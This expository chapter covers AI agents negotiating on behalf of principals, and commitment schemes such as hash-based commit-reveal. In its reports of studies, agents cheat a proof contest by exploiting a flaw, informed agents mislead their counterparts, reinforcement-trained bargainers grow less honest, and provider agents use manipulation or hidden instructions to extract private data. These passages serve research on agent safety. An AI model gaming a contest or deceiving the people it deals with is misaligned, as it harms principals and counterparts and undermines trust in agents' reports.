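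One agent, prover-rho, clearly saw the flaw and declined to use it. It built a test file, confirmed that the exploit worked, posted a warning on the public board and filed a bug report. But reporting a flaw doesn't prove that an agent refrained from exploiting it, since according to Clark, some of the agents that had cheated also sent in technical fixes.

The protesters failed because they had no effective way to respond. They sent their reports to a feedback channel that nobody was reading during the run, and they couldn't dispute a proof, remove it from the library or reopen a problem. Like the laptop agent that has to post its offer first, they could fully understand their position and still have no better option.

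The scores would not distinguish these cases, since an agent that misses a flaw and one that refuses to use it both submit no fraudulent proofs. The tester can distinguish them by telling the agent about the flaw, as in the laptop test. An agent that acknowledges the flaw and still doesn't use it is choosing not to. In a further run, the tester can give the agent a way to act, such as a complaint channel that somebody reads or a right to pause the contest. If its principal does better only in this run, the agent had lacked a remedy. In the DeepMind experiment, a rule that froze the remaining problems once several agents disputed a proof might have stopped the losses, but cheats could then have used false complaints to delay honest rivals.

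## Dishonest counterparts and evidence of security

An agent often has to trust what it is told about the rules. It may read in its instructions that the platform keeps offers sealed, but it can't inspect the platform to check. If the statement is false, even an agent that reasons perfectly about sealed offers will base its bids on the wrong rules. The closest test of how agents handle such statements is *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026), which showed ten models different evidence about the security of a negotiation and measured how much each model gave away.

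### Selling a secret

The negotiation was over an invention. A buyer won't pay for an idea it hasn't seen, but once it has, it can use the idea without paying. An inventor who expects this holds back the details, and a sale that would have helped both sides falls through. Economists call this Arrow's disclosure paradox. It arises because the buyer learns the secret before committing to pay.

In 2025, Stephenson and colleagues proposed a protocol called an "NDAI zone" to remove the problem. Both sides send agents into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that outsiders can't read or alter. If the agents reach a deal, the program releases the invention's details and the payment commitment together. If they don't, it deletes the conversation and the buyer learns nothing. The inventor's agent then has no reason to withhold anything, provided it knows where it is running.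 But a language model works the same way on an ordinary server, so everything it knows about its surroundings comes from text in its input.

Bottazzi and Park turned to this question after an earlier trial went wrong. In that trial, models played Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, with and without protected negotiations. The models formed fewer and weaker alliances with protection, and the researchers suspected that the models weren't taking it into account.

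In the new experiment, the inventor's agent answered a single message in which a buyer's agent asked for full technical details. There were four versions of the agent's instructions:

- The first stated that the agent had no protection and that its messages might leak.
- The second stated that it was inside a trusted execution environment.
- The third made the same claim and gave the agent a tool for requesting an attestation, the hardware's signed statement that the right program is running unaltered. The attestation passed.
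- The fourth was identical to the third, but the attestation failed.

The experiment used ten inventions and ran each case five times, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored each reply from 0 (revealing nothing) to 1 (revealing every proprietary detail).

| | No protection | Protection claimed | Attestation passes | Attestation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |
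| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |

The bare claim raised average disclosure by almost half, although it came with no evidence. All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation than after the bare claim. A passing attestation barely changed the average because large changes cancelled out, with seven models disclosing more and three disclosing less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both older models, account for most of the decline among those three. Without them, the average would have risen from 0.39 to 0.54. Each of the two revealed nothing in at least half of its replies after a passing attestation.

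### A warning is not a discovery

Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can reliably detect danger signals but can't reliably verify safety. The first half of that conclusion gives the models too much credit, because a tool reported that the check had failed, and their instructions required them to run the check and consider its result. This resembles the run of the laptop test in which the tester tells the agent that its rival will read its offer. It shows that agents act on a warning, but not that they would have asked for an attestation themselves or noticed a leak that nobody had told them about.

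The models also reacted to the failed check more strongly than the risk of a leak can explain. The conversation is equally unprotected in the first and fourth versions, yet every model disclosed less in the fourth. That may be sensible, because a false claim of security suggests that somebody is after the invention, whereas someone who admits there is no protection is at least being honest. GPT-5.2 was the least cautious, revealing more after a failed check than five of the other nine models did after a passing one.

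The second half of the conclusion depends on treating disclosure as a measure of belief. An agent may be convinced that its environment is secure and still withhold some details, perhaps until the two sides have agreed on a price. Bottazzi and Park acknowledge that, for some models, the relationship between security and disclosure may be more complicated than their measure allows for.

They also simulated the attestation. None of the agents ran in a protected environment, partly because nobody outside a real one could have read the replies. The agents that became most open after the check passed were therefore the ones most misled by false evidence. Their only evidence was a tool's report that the attestation was valid, and whoever controls the tool can fake that report, so an agent that ignored it might be reasoning well. The principal would do better to have ordinary software verify the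 hardware's signature and start the agent only if the signature is genuine.

### When one side knows more

A counterpart can also mislead an agent about the deal itself. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of agents haggled over groceries such as a kilogram of rice. Each agent had a limit, the worst price it could accept without losing money. For up to six rounds, both agents sent a price and a message at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

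In some trials, both agents knew both limits. In others, one agent knew both, while the other knew only its own limit and the range in which its counterpart's must lie. With all five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the uninformed side took most of the gain from trade (the difference between the two limits), whereas economic theory predicts that the informed side will. Depending on the model, uninformed buyers took between 58% and 70% of the gain, and uninformed sellers between 62% and 68%. When both agents knew both limits, the split was close to even.

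The informed agents tried to mislead. A judge model rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful), and their average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one trial, a seller running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could have accepted $1.29 but presented $1.95 as a fair price. The uninformed agents were somewhat trusting, with average credulity scores of 2.3 to 2.7, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. A second judge model ranked the experiments in almost the same order but distinguished lying from misleading differently, so the overall pattern matters more than the exact scores.

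Miceli-Barone and colleagues point to the opening offers to explain why the trusting side won. A rice seller that knows only that the buyer's limit is between $2.10 and $3.00 may start near $3.00, even if this buyer can pay no more than $2.40. Agents that didn't know the other side's limit opened beyond it in about two-thirds of trials, compared with 5% to 7% for agents that did. Informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more, perhaps because knowing that a deal was possible made them more willing to settle.

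The result may not carry over to other set-ups. The two limits always left room for a deal, both sides ran on the same model, and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, didn't show the reversal. Even so, testing a protocol by having two copies of a model play against each other could make a serious information leak look harmless, or even helpful to its victim, because the side with the extra information can't use it well. The exploitability formula assumes a best-informed opponent that plays well, and a later model may come much closer to that.

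### Training for profit

Training can close some of this gap. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. They based the reward on the agent's own share of the gain and did not directly reward or penalise deception.

When the trained buyer knew the seller's limit, it moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the available gain. When the trained seller knew the buyer's limit, it gained 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. Honesty scores fell by 0.35 points for buyers and by as much as 0.72 for sellers. With one training method, the seller's average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so buyers typically paid more than the goods were worth to them. A hard budget limit outside the model would have blocked those deals.

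Learning to bargain harder didn't make the agents more suspicious, and trained buyers became slightly more credulous when neither side knew the other's limit. A model trained to play both roles against itself closed fewer deals, which wasted up to 14% of the available gain, and the deals it made favoured the seller.

Removing the free-text messages and leaving only the prices shrank the trained buyer's price advantage over the untrained model from 22% of the gain to 1%, so the advantage had depended almost entirely on what the buyer wrote. The trained seller kept its price advantage but closed only 2.5% of deals instead of 63%. A numbers-only channel would have protected sellers from the trained buyer, but it would also have prevented most trade with the trained seller. Checking the messages for lies is not enough either. In one transcript, the jointly trained model wrote much the same bland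 pleasantries as the untrained one while making offers beyond what the counterpart could accept.

### The price of giving away a limit

A tester can measure the harm a leak does by scripting an opponent that exploits it. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) did this for everyday negotiations such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. If an agent revealed the worst terms its principal would accept, the scripted counterpart offered exactly those terms and would not change its offer.

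Liu scored results on a scale from 0, for a deal at the principal's limit, to 1, for the best deal a faithful agent could get. A simple rule-based negotiator averaged 0.70 when it kept its private information to itself. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else, it averaged 0.00. The same sentence lowered the scores of two language models by about 0.3 each in negotiations that ended in a deal with or without it.

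Many models revealed their principal's limit unprompted. The 17 models tested, all of which anyone can download and run, stated the limit in between 2% and 80% of their negotiations. All but one revealed the limit more often than they broke it. Of the 13,755 agreements reached, 48% involved at least one breach of duty, such as revealing private information or accepting terms the principal had asked to approve first. A principal who saw only that the deal was within the limit would miss most of these breaches. The tests left out the leading commercial models, and the scripted opponent was harsher than today's agents, so the losses are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

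Liu also ran each situation with a cooperative counterpart and with several kinds of pressure. Instructions hidden in the counterpart's messages raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points. Pretexts for extracting information raised it by 4 points. False deadlines and invented legal limits had no clear effect.

In disputes with institutions, one form of pressure was to misstate the procedure. The counterpart claimed that its offer was final and that the agent couldn't escalate the dispute, when it always could. Agents escalated anyway in 56% of these negotiations, and the rate for individual models ranged from 7% to 75%. This comes close to testing whether an agent believes what a counterpart tells it about the rules. But an agent that escalates may not have recognized that the claim was false, since it may escalate whenever it dislikes an offer.

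Liu tried three remedies on one of the models. A checklist of duties didn't significantly change how often the model served its principal faithfully. Another set of instructions reduced breaches but also cut the share of negotiations ending in a deal from 59% to 26%. A software guard stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it couldn't stop the model from revealing secrets because it didn't inspect the messages.

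### Counterparts that manipulate

Agents for shops and service providers have good reasons to ask questions, which makes it hard to tell when they are asking for too much. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested seven models as personal assistants with access to a user's emails and records. Each assistant planned a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package with a provider's agent, which tried to obtain private information or push the assistant into something the user didn't want.

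Across the models tested on all three tasks, attempts to obtain private information succeeded about 64% of the time on average, and attempts to cause an unwanted action about 33%. GPT-5 gave away private information in 85% of attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 38%. GPT-5 also accepted overpriced or unnecessary extras in 48% to 66% of attempts, depending on the task. Claude Sonnet 4 took unwanted actions in only 11% of attempts but leaked private information in 73%. An agent that protects its principal's money may therefore still reveal information that helps a counterpart bargain.

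The models that leaked most tended to produce the most complete plans. On the travel task, Claude Haiku 3.5 gave in to only 2% of attempts to cause an unwanted action but completed just 64% of the required parts of the plan. A model may look secure because it does less, like the agent that walks away from every auction. Some of the assistants' failures came from the set-up, which gave them no trusted source against which to check a provider's claims. Gomaa and colleagues suggest giving agents a way to verify what a provider says it requires. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

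In the MIT negotiation competition, Vaccaro and colleagues had agents rate how satisfied they were after each negotiation. Opponents' ratings placed the agent that used prompt injection in the bottom 12% of all agents. The opponents gave these ratings after the negotiations had ended, so the ratings couldn't protect them. The low ratings also don't show that the opponents understood what had happened, because an agent may be dissatisfied simply with a poor deal.

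Agents responded differently to open hostility. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent designed to win by ruthless tactics. Its counterparts routinely walked away, and it struggled to claim value because it made so few deals. Walking away limits a loss, but these counterparts did so when the hostility was plain from the conversation. A polite counterpart or a rule that subtly favours one side gives no such signal.

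Friendliness can serve the same end. Another entrant told its agent to build rapport above all else, then use everything it had learned to get as much as possible from the deal. According to MIT Sloan, the agent claimed value effectively and left its counterparts satisfied. They may not have done badly, because the agent was also good at finding terms that helped both sides, but their satisfaction wouldn't have shown how the two sides divided the gain. More generally, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents did well mainly because they reached more deals. In negotiations over several issues, warm agents earned fewer points per deal than colder agents.

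### Sellers that misdescribe their goods

In a market, a buyer may find out about a lie only after paying. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, built a simulated online market in which GPT-4o played every buyer and seller. Sellers chose whether to offer high-quality or low-quality goods and how to advertise them. Prices were fixed, so a seller earned $4 on a high-quality item advertised honestly, $1 on a low-quality item advertised honestly and $6 on a low-quality item advertised as high-quality. A buyer who believed the false advertisement and bought the item lost $4.

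When buyers could respond only with good or bad ratings, an average of 45.8 sales per run, about 13% of the total, were of misdescribed goods. Lei and colleagues then let sellers back their claims with a deposit, called a warrant. The deposit on an item advertised as high-quality was $8. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and received the deposit if the claim was false. Sales of misdescribed goods fell to 14.0 per run, about 3% of the total, and both buyers and honest trade did better.

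This can work even if buyers can't spot a lie in advance, because a successful challenge turns the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss and leaves the buyer $3 ahead instead of $4 behind. If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, a seller that lies with a deposit at stake earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from honestly selling a high-quality item whenever p is above one-quarter. But the deposit was voluntary, so a seller could still lie without one and keep the full $6. The arrangement therefore also needs buyers to be wary of claims without a deposit.

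The researchers also asked sellers about their plans before the sellers acted. In the market that relied on ratings alone, every seller planned to take advantage of the final stage, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. This is evidence that GPT-4o can recognise a weakness in the rules, at least when questions draw attention to it. The sellers' behaviour was less clear-cut. Low-quality goods were most common in the first round, before any ratings had appeared, although sellers may have described some of them honestly.

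Lei and colleagues ran each version of the market only five times, and the results varied widely. In further runs, sellers could talk to one another and received messages about financial pressure. With ratings alone, misdescribed sales averaged 7 to 10 per run, compared with 45.8 in the original runs. Deposits reduced them to zero or one under two kinds of pressure, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 during a price war. Deposits helped in most conditions, but their effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed the sellers' behaviour.

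### What the people represented noticed

If agents miss a bad deal, their principals might still catch it. Anthropic could observe this in Project Deal, its market for employees' belongings. The company ran the market four times in parallel, and only the trades from one run were carried out. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants did not know which model represented them.

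The stronger model, Opus, got better prices than Haiku as both seller and buyer. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. One seller's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

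Participants rated deals by Opus and Haiku agents as about equally fair, with averages of 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus set of purchases and sales higher and 11 ranked the Haiku set higher, a split that could easily be due to chance.

These people had seen the results of all four runs, so they could compare prices across them. But their rankings also reflect which items changed hands, and somebody may reasonably prefer a set with a better book at a slightly worse price. With so few people, the survey could also have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

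Project Deal measured whether people noticed afterwards that they had done worse because their agent bargained less well, and on the whole they didn't. The Opus and Haiku agents worked under the same rules, so the study did not test a flawed protocol, nor did it test whether the agents themselves were aware of the disadvantage. There is little reason to expect people to be better at noticing a loss caused by the order of messages, which leaves even less evidence in the final deal.

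Telling agents to bargain aggressively didn't help much. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which agents traded books, also found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Its market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their principals. After a five-minute chat, an agent asked to compare two books agreed with its principal 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

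Complaints from principals are therefore an unreliable way to detect a bad protocol. In Project Deal, Anthropic found the price gap by comparing what the same items sold for in different runs. A platform operator could make a similar comparison by replaying a sample of negotiations with the two agents' positions in the protocol swapped.

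## Hiding choices until everyone has made one

A protocol that hides every choice until all parties have made one can protect even agents that don't notice they could be exploited. A go-between can hold back the early messages, but both sides must then trust it not to read them or pass them on too soon. A commitment scheme keeps the choices hidden without requiring that trust.

### A coin toss by telephone

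In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagined that Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin over the phone to decide who gets the car. If Bob calls "heads" before Alice tosses the coin, she can tell him he lost whatever the result. If she announces the result before he calls, he can't lose. In both cases whoever goes last wins, as in matching pennies when the first player's choice is visible.

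In Blum's solution, Alice commits to a secret before Bob guesses. In the simplest version, they agree on a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. Alice picks a whole number, applies the function and sends Bob the result. Bob guesses whether her number is even or odd. Alice then sends the number itself, and Bob repeats the calculation to check that she hasn't changed it.

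This is fair only if the result gives no clue to whether the number is even or odd, and an ordinary one-way function might give one. Blum therefore used squares and remainders. With very small numbers, the toss goes like this:

1. Bob picks two prime numbers, 7 and 11, and sends Alice only their product, 77.
2. Alice picks 9. Its square, 81, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77, so she sends Bob 4.
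3. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 4: they are 2, 9, 68 and 75. A quick calculation called the Jacobi symbol gives +1 for 9 and 68, and −1 for 2 and 75. Bob guesses that Alice's number gives +1.
4. Alice sends 9. Bob checks that its square leaves 4, calculates the symbol and finds that he has won.

Bob can list all four numbers, but he can't tell which one Alice started from. Alice would like to switch to 2, but finding it would give her Bob's primes, because 9 − 2 = 7 and 9 + 2 = 11. Anyone can factor 77, so Blum used products of 160 digits. He estimated that 1,000 of the fastest computers of 1980 could not factor one in five years.

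Bob could cheat by choosing a product for which all the possible numbers give the same symbol. Alice can test for this by having him answer 80 random challenges. A bad product would pass each one only half the time, so its chance of passing all 80 is 1 in 2⁸⁰.

Two agents could use such a toss whenever the rules require a random choice, for example to decide who makes the final offer or which file format to use. Neither could steer the result, even if it would gain by doing so.

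### Hiding and binding

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, write a commitment as

com = Commit(m; ρ)

where m is the choice and ρ is a random number. The sender publishes com now and opens it later by revealing m and ρ, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. The scheme is hiding if com gives away nothing about m. It is binding if the sender can't find a different choice that opens the same com.

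A scheme can have either property against an opponent with unlimited computing power, but Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025) note in *Pseudo-Equilibria* that no scheme can have both against such an opponent. If a commitment fits only one choice, an opponent with unlimited power can try every combination of choice and random number until one fits. If it fits several choices, a sender with unlimited power can find a way to open it as a different choice.

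Blum's scheme hides the choice perfectly, and its binding depends on factoring being hard, while other schemes bind perfectly but rely on a hard problem for hiding. The difference matters most when a commitment may stay unopened. A sender benefits from breaking the binding only before it opens the commitment, but a rival could store an unopened commitment and read it years later if the hiding fails. A bidder that never wants to reveal a losing offer should therefore prefer perfect hiding. Either type works for an exchange that opens every commitment within minutes.

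### Rock-paper-scissors with a hash

Software now usually makes commitments with a hash function. A common one, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into a 64-character string. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a text from its hash or to find two texts with the same hash.

Suppose agents A and B play rock-paper-scissors, and A chooses rock while B chooses paper. Each agent's software draws a random number 128 bits long and calculates a hash:

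- A's hash = SHA-256(session 4821, round 1, A, rock, A's random number)
- B's hash = SHA-256(session 4821, round 1, B, paper, B's random number)

They then exchange four messages:

| Message | Content | What the receiver's software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A to B | A's hash | B records it as A's only commitment for this round |
| 2. B to A | B's hash | A records it as B's only commitment for this round, and only now prepares to open its own |
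| 3. A to B | "Rock" and A's random number | B checks that rock is a legal move, recalculates the hash with A's name, the session and the round, and compares it with message 1 |
| 4. B to A | "Paper" and B's random number | A makes the same checks against message 2 |

If both hashes match, B wins. If one doesn't, the agents apply whatever penalty they agreed on beforehand.

B learns A's move from message 3, before it sends message 4, but it can't switch its own move without finding a random number that, together with the new move, gives the hash it already sent. A can't work out B's move from message 2 either. With three moves and 2¹²⁸ possible random numbers, it would have to try about 10³⁹ combinations, which would take about 30 billion billion years at a trillion per second. B could still refuse to reveal its move if it sees that it has lost, and preventing that requires a separate remedy.

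Seeing the other player's hash first is therefore no advantage, although people often assume it is. CodeHawks' *Rock Paper Scissors* (2025) comes from a beginner-friendly contest to find flaws in a blockchain version of the game, the same contest in which a reviewer wrongly reported that moves were visible. Here the reviewer claimed that the second player could choose a better move after seeing the first player's hash. The reviewer's test didn't support this, because it had one player choose rock and the other choose paper without using the hash. One of the suggested fixes was a commit-and-reveal scheme, which the game already had. The judge rejected the report.

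### Guessable random numbers

If A hashes the word "rock" alone, B can hash all three moves and see which one matches A's hash. Whole-dollar offers from $0 to $10,000 are hardly any safer, since a computer can hash all 10,001 of them in a fraction of a second.

A predictable number is almost as bad as none. In the contest's game, each player supplied its own number, called a salt. A reviewer warned CodeHawks that people might use "password", a timestamp, their own blockchain address or nothing at all. An attacker needs only three hashes to test each guess at the salt. The CodeHawks judge accepted a report of this weakness, including the case of a zero salt, and rated it medium severity.

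The fix is to hash each choice together with a fresh number of at least 128 bits from a cryptographic random-number generator. The player's own software has to provide the number, because the contract receives only a hash and can't check whether the number was random.

### Copied commitments

A player can also copy a commitment without being able to read it. In a CodeHawks report that the judge accepted as medium severity, the attacker sees its opponent's hash among the pending transactions and submits the same hash as its own. When the opponent reveals its move and salt, the attacker submits the same two values. The contract accepts them, so every round ends in a tie.

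The copier gains nothing on average against a player that chooses at random, because a tie is worth the same as the expected result of fair play. But in matching pennies, the player that wins when the choices match could win every time by copying its rival's hash, waiting for the rival to reveal its choice, and then revealing the same one.

Another reviewer reported the same copying attack to CodeHawks and rated its severity high, but the judge rejected that report as an "incorrect statement". Since the two reports describe the same steps, a rejection is poor evidence that the code is safe. A designer can find out whether the attack works by running it in a test copy of the system.

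The flaw also appears in professional work. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2020) reviewed UMA, a service on which token holders vote to settle disputed prices. UMA hid votes behind hashes so that people would not follow the majority, and it rewarded voters on the winning side. But nothing tied a hash to a voter. Anyone could copy the hash of a voter with many tokens, wait for that voter to reveal the vote, and then reveal the same vote. Others who noticed the copying might join in, making that vote more likely to win. OpenZeppelin rated the flaw high in severity, and UMA fixed it.

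OpenZeppelin's *Secrets, Integrity and Imitation* attributes the mistake to confusing confidentiality with authentication. Hiding a message keeps others from reading it, but doesn't prove who sent it. UMA's *the power of blind consensus* says the protocol's separate phases for committing and opening prevent lazy copying, but separate phases alone did not prevent it in 2020.

The fix is to include the sender's identity in the hashed text. If B copies A's hash, the check on B's opening will use B's name and produce a different hash. A CodeHawks reviewer showed that this requires changing one line in the contest's game. Rejecting duplicate hashes is a weaker fix, because if the copy arrives first, the system will reject the original.

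### Openings before all the choices are fixed

In the table above, A waits for B's hash before it opens its own. The contest's contract did not always enforce this. One reviewer showed CodeHawks how the flaw worked in a game of three rounds with a ten-minute limit:

1. In round one, both players commit, and the contract sets a deadline ten minutes ahead for opening.
2. They open quickly, and round two begins. The contract keeps the old deadline, which hasn't passed.
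3. A commits to rock and opens immediately. The contract should refuse, because B hasn't committed, but it checks only the deadline.
4. B sees "rock" among the pending transactions, commits to paper, opens and wins.

The judge accepted this report and rated it high. But the CodeHawks judge rejected a vaguer report, which said that a player could open too early but didn't mention the leftover deadline. Without that deadline, the contract apparently refuses early openings, which may explain the different verdicts.

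Clearing the deadline after each round repairs the flaw. *Rock Paper Scissors* (vtim99077, 2025) proposes a more direct repair that doesn't rely on a timer, in which the contract refuses any opening until it holds both commitments. Even under the flawed contract, A's software can protect A by waiting for B's commitment before it sends anything.

Anything else that affects the result must also be final before anyone reveals a choice. OpenZeppelin found that UMA counted each voter's tokens only when someone revealed the first vote. A voter who saw that reveal waiting in the transaction queue could buy or sell tokens before the count, changing the weight of their own sealed vote. UMA added a way to take the count earlier but left it optional because it considered the attack difficult and barely profitable.

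A party can also commit too late, after it has seen information it can exploit. Luck and colleagues studied audits in which a company commits to an AI model so that it can't substitute another one after passing. In many of the published schemes, the company could see the test data before it committed. Luck and colleagues showed that the company could then forge training data to suit the test, even though the commitment itself worked properly. One model scored over 99% on the audit data and below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. A safe audit uses fresh data that the auditor withholds until the company has committed.

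### Reused commitments

If A commits to rock twice with the same random number, and the hash covers only the move and that number, both hashes will be identical. B can keep a list of old hashes and the moves behind them, recognise the repeat and play paper. The CodeHawks judge accepted two reports of this flaw and rated both medium severity. One proposed adding the time to the hashed text. The other recommended adding the game's ID and suggested adding the player's address.

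These additions make the repeated hash look different, but they don't protect a player that reuses its random number. Once A has opened its first commitment, B knows the number. B can then hash each of the three moves with that number and the new time or game ID, both of which are public. Only a fresh random number for every commitment prevents this.

Including the session and the round in the hashed text keeps old messages from being reused. After a round ends, A's hash and opening are both public, so somebody could otherwise resend them in A's name in a later round. Signatures alone don't prevent this, since A did sign the old messages, but the old opening will fail the check if its text names a different session or round. Blum took a similar precaution in 1981, when he had Alice and Bob repeat the details of their toss in each signed message so that a court could tell which transaction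 it belonged to.

The CodeHawks judge rejected a report that recommended adding both the game's ID and the round to the hashed text. The recommendation was sound, but nothing in the hashed text can prevent the attack the report described, in which a player commits in several games and reveals its choice only where it would win.

### Agents need somewhere to keep a secret

Unlike a person, a language model in an ordinary chat often can't think of a move and remember it, because it carries nothing from one turn to the next except the text in its input. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, demonstrated this with ChatGPT Voice in November 2026. They asked it to choose a secret five-digit number with no repeated digits and to score guesses by how many digits were in the right place and how many were correct but misplaced.

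In all five games, ChatGPT said it had picked a number, but its answers became contradictory between the fourth and seventh guesses. In one game, only 73685 fit its first six answers, but when the player guessed that number, ChatGPT replied that just two digits were in the right place. When asked for its number at the end, it named one that contradicted its earlier answers in four games and said it had forgotten the number in the other.

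Five games on one account are a small sample, but the cause applies to any model without private storage. Many systems discard a model's hidden reasoning after each turn. Some newer ones keep it, so the model can keep a secret if it records it there.

A model could give consistent answers without having committed to anything. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that had no number but always gave an answer that fitted its earlier ones. Players needed an average of 5.92 guesses, the same as with an honest host. A dishonest host that chose its answers to keep as many numbers as possible in play raised the average to 8.37. It never contradicted itself, so only a commitment made before the first guess would expose it.

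Their remedy is a program outside the model. The program draws the number and a 128-bit salt, gives the model their SHA-256 hash to announce, scores each guess and reveals the number at the end. The model can't read the number during the game, so nobody can talk it into revealing the number.

An agent that has to work out its own choice, such as an offer for the laptops, can pass it to a similar tool. The tool adds the random number, stores both and returns only the hash. Software should calculate the hash because one wrong character in it would make an honest opening fail.

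The offer must also stay out of everything the rival can read until the rival has committed. The hash protects nothing if the agent writes "I will offer $4,000" in a shared log, or if the platform shows both sides the agent's instructions to the tool. The agent might also reveal its offer if the rival asks, as many of Liu's models did with their principals' limits. A simple safeguard is to hold back the rival's messages from when the agent starts considering its offer until both hashes have arrived.

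The random number should come from the tool as well. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) asked 11 models to draw numbers from 15 probability distributions. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of the models failed on every distribution. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), most models favoured 3, 7 and their negatives when asked for a random whole number between −10 and 10.

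Most of those models did much better with four-digit PINs, but even a perfectly random PIN is too short to use here, because an attacker can try all 10,000 PINs with each of the three moves in 30,000 hashes. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that strong models can produce fairly good random numbers by working through a standard algorithm step by step. But the algorithm needs a starting value, and anyone who guesses or reads that value can repeat the steps and get the same numbers.

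A commitment also can't hide a habit, such as the bias Foster found towards the first option. In games where the best play is random, the tool should also choose the move at random, using probabilities that the principal or the designer has worked out.

### When the designer can ignore the cryptography

A designer who calculates the exploitability of a protocol with commitments will probably assume the commitments are perfectly secure. Real commitments always have a tiny chance of being broken, which standard game theory has difficulty handling.

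Psomas and colleagues use a guessing game to illustrate the problem. One player commits to a string of κ zeros and ones, and the other wins 1 point by guessing the whole string and loses 1 otherwise. If the commitment is perfect, the guesser can't do better than a random guess, which succeeds with probability 1/2^κ. With a real commitment scheme, trying to break it raises the guesser's chances very slightly, and the model has no penalty for trying. Random guessing is therefore no longer part of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If the prize is large enough, even a tiny chance of success makes the average gain look large.

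The same thing can happen in another of their examples, an auction where each bidder badly wants to know who values the item most. The winner pays the second-highest bid, and the auctioneer opens only the commitment to that bid, from a shuffled list that hides who made it. A bidder could bid an enormous amount to be sure of winning, so that the opened commitment belongs to its strongest rival, and then try to undo the shuffle to identify that rival. If the knowledge is valuable enough, honest bidding stops being a Nash equilibrium, even though trying to undo the shuffle almost never works.

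Psomas and colleagues' solution is to compare results that a player could observe. Imagine that the player tries its current strategy m times, tries an alternative m times, and compares its average winnings. The strategies form a pseudo-Nash equilibrium if, for every player and every alternative,

P(alternative's average ≥ current average) − P(current average ≥ alternative's average) ≤ ε

where P means probability and ε is a very small number. An alternative therefore counts as better only if it comes out ahead noticeably more often than it comes out behind.

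Suppose one strategy pays $0 or $2 with equal probability, for an average of $1. Another pays 2²⁵⁶ dollars with a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁸, and otherwise nothing, for a theoretical average of 2¹²⁸ dollars. A player that tried each a million times would almost certainly earn about $1 per try from the first and nothing from the second, because the chance of winning the second strategy's prize even once is about 3 in 10³³.

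Their main theorem shows that any set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium with perfect commitments is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium with real ones. If certain conditions hold, a designer can therefore analyse the sealed laptop auction with ordinary arithmetic and ignore the hash function.

The commitments' security must depend on facts about the world, such as the difficulty of a calculation, rather than on participants' good behaviour. A system that is secure only if most of its operators are honest doesn't qualify, because the operators may profit from dishonesty. The players must also have realistic computing power. The theorem covers only one player changing strategy at a time, so it doesn't apply to two bidders who collude.

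The software must also behave like the perfect commitment it replaces. The contest's contract accepted copied hashes and early openings, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it, however strong its hash function was. Finally, the theoretical game has to include every move that the real one allows. In a second version of their guessing game, Psomas and colleagues specify that a player who refuses to open loses as much as if the other player had guessed every bit. Without such a rule, a player could avoid a bad result by refusing to open.

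## When a party leaves before the end

A party can make a commitment and then refuse to open it. In the four-message game of rock-paper-scissors, B can stop replying if A opens its commitment and B sees that it has lost. This is an abort, and cryptographers call it selective when a party leaves only if it dislikes the result. The last-mover advantage remains because one party still learns the result first.

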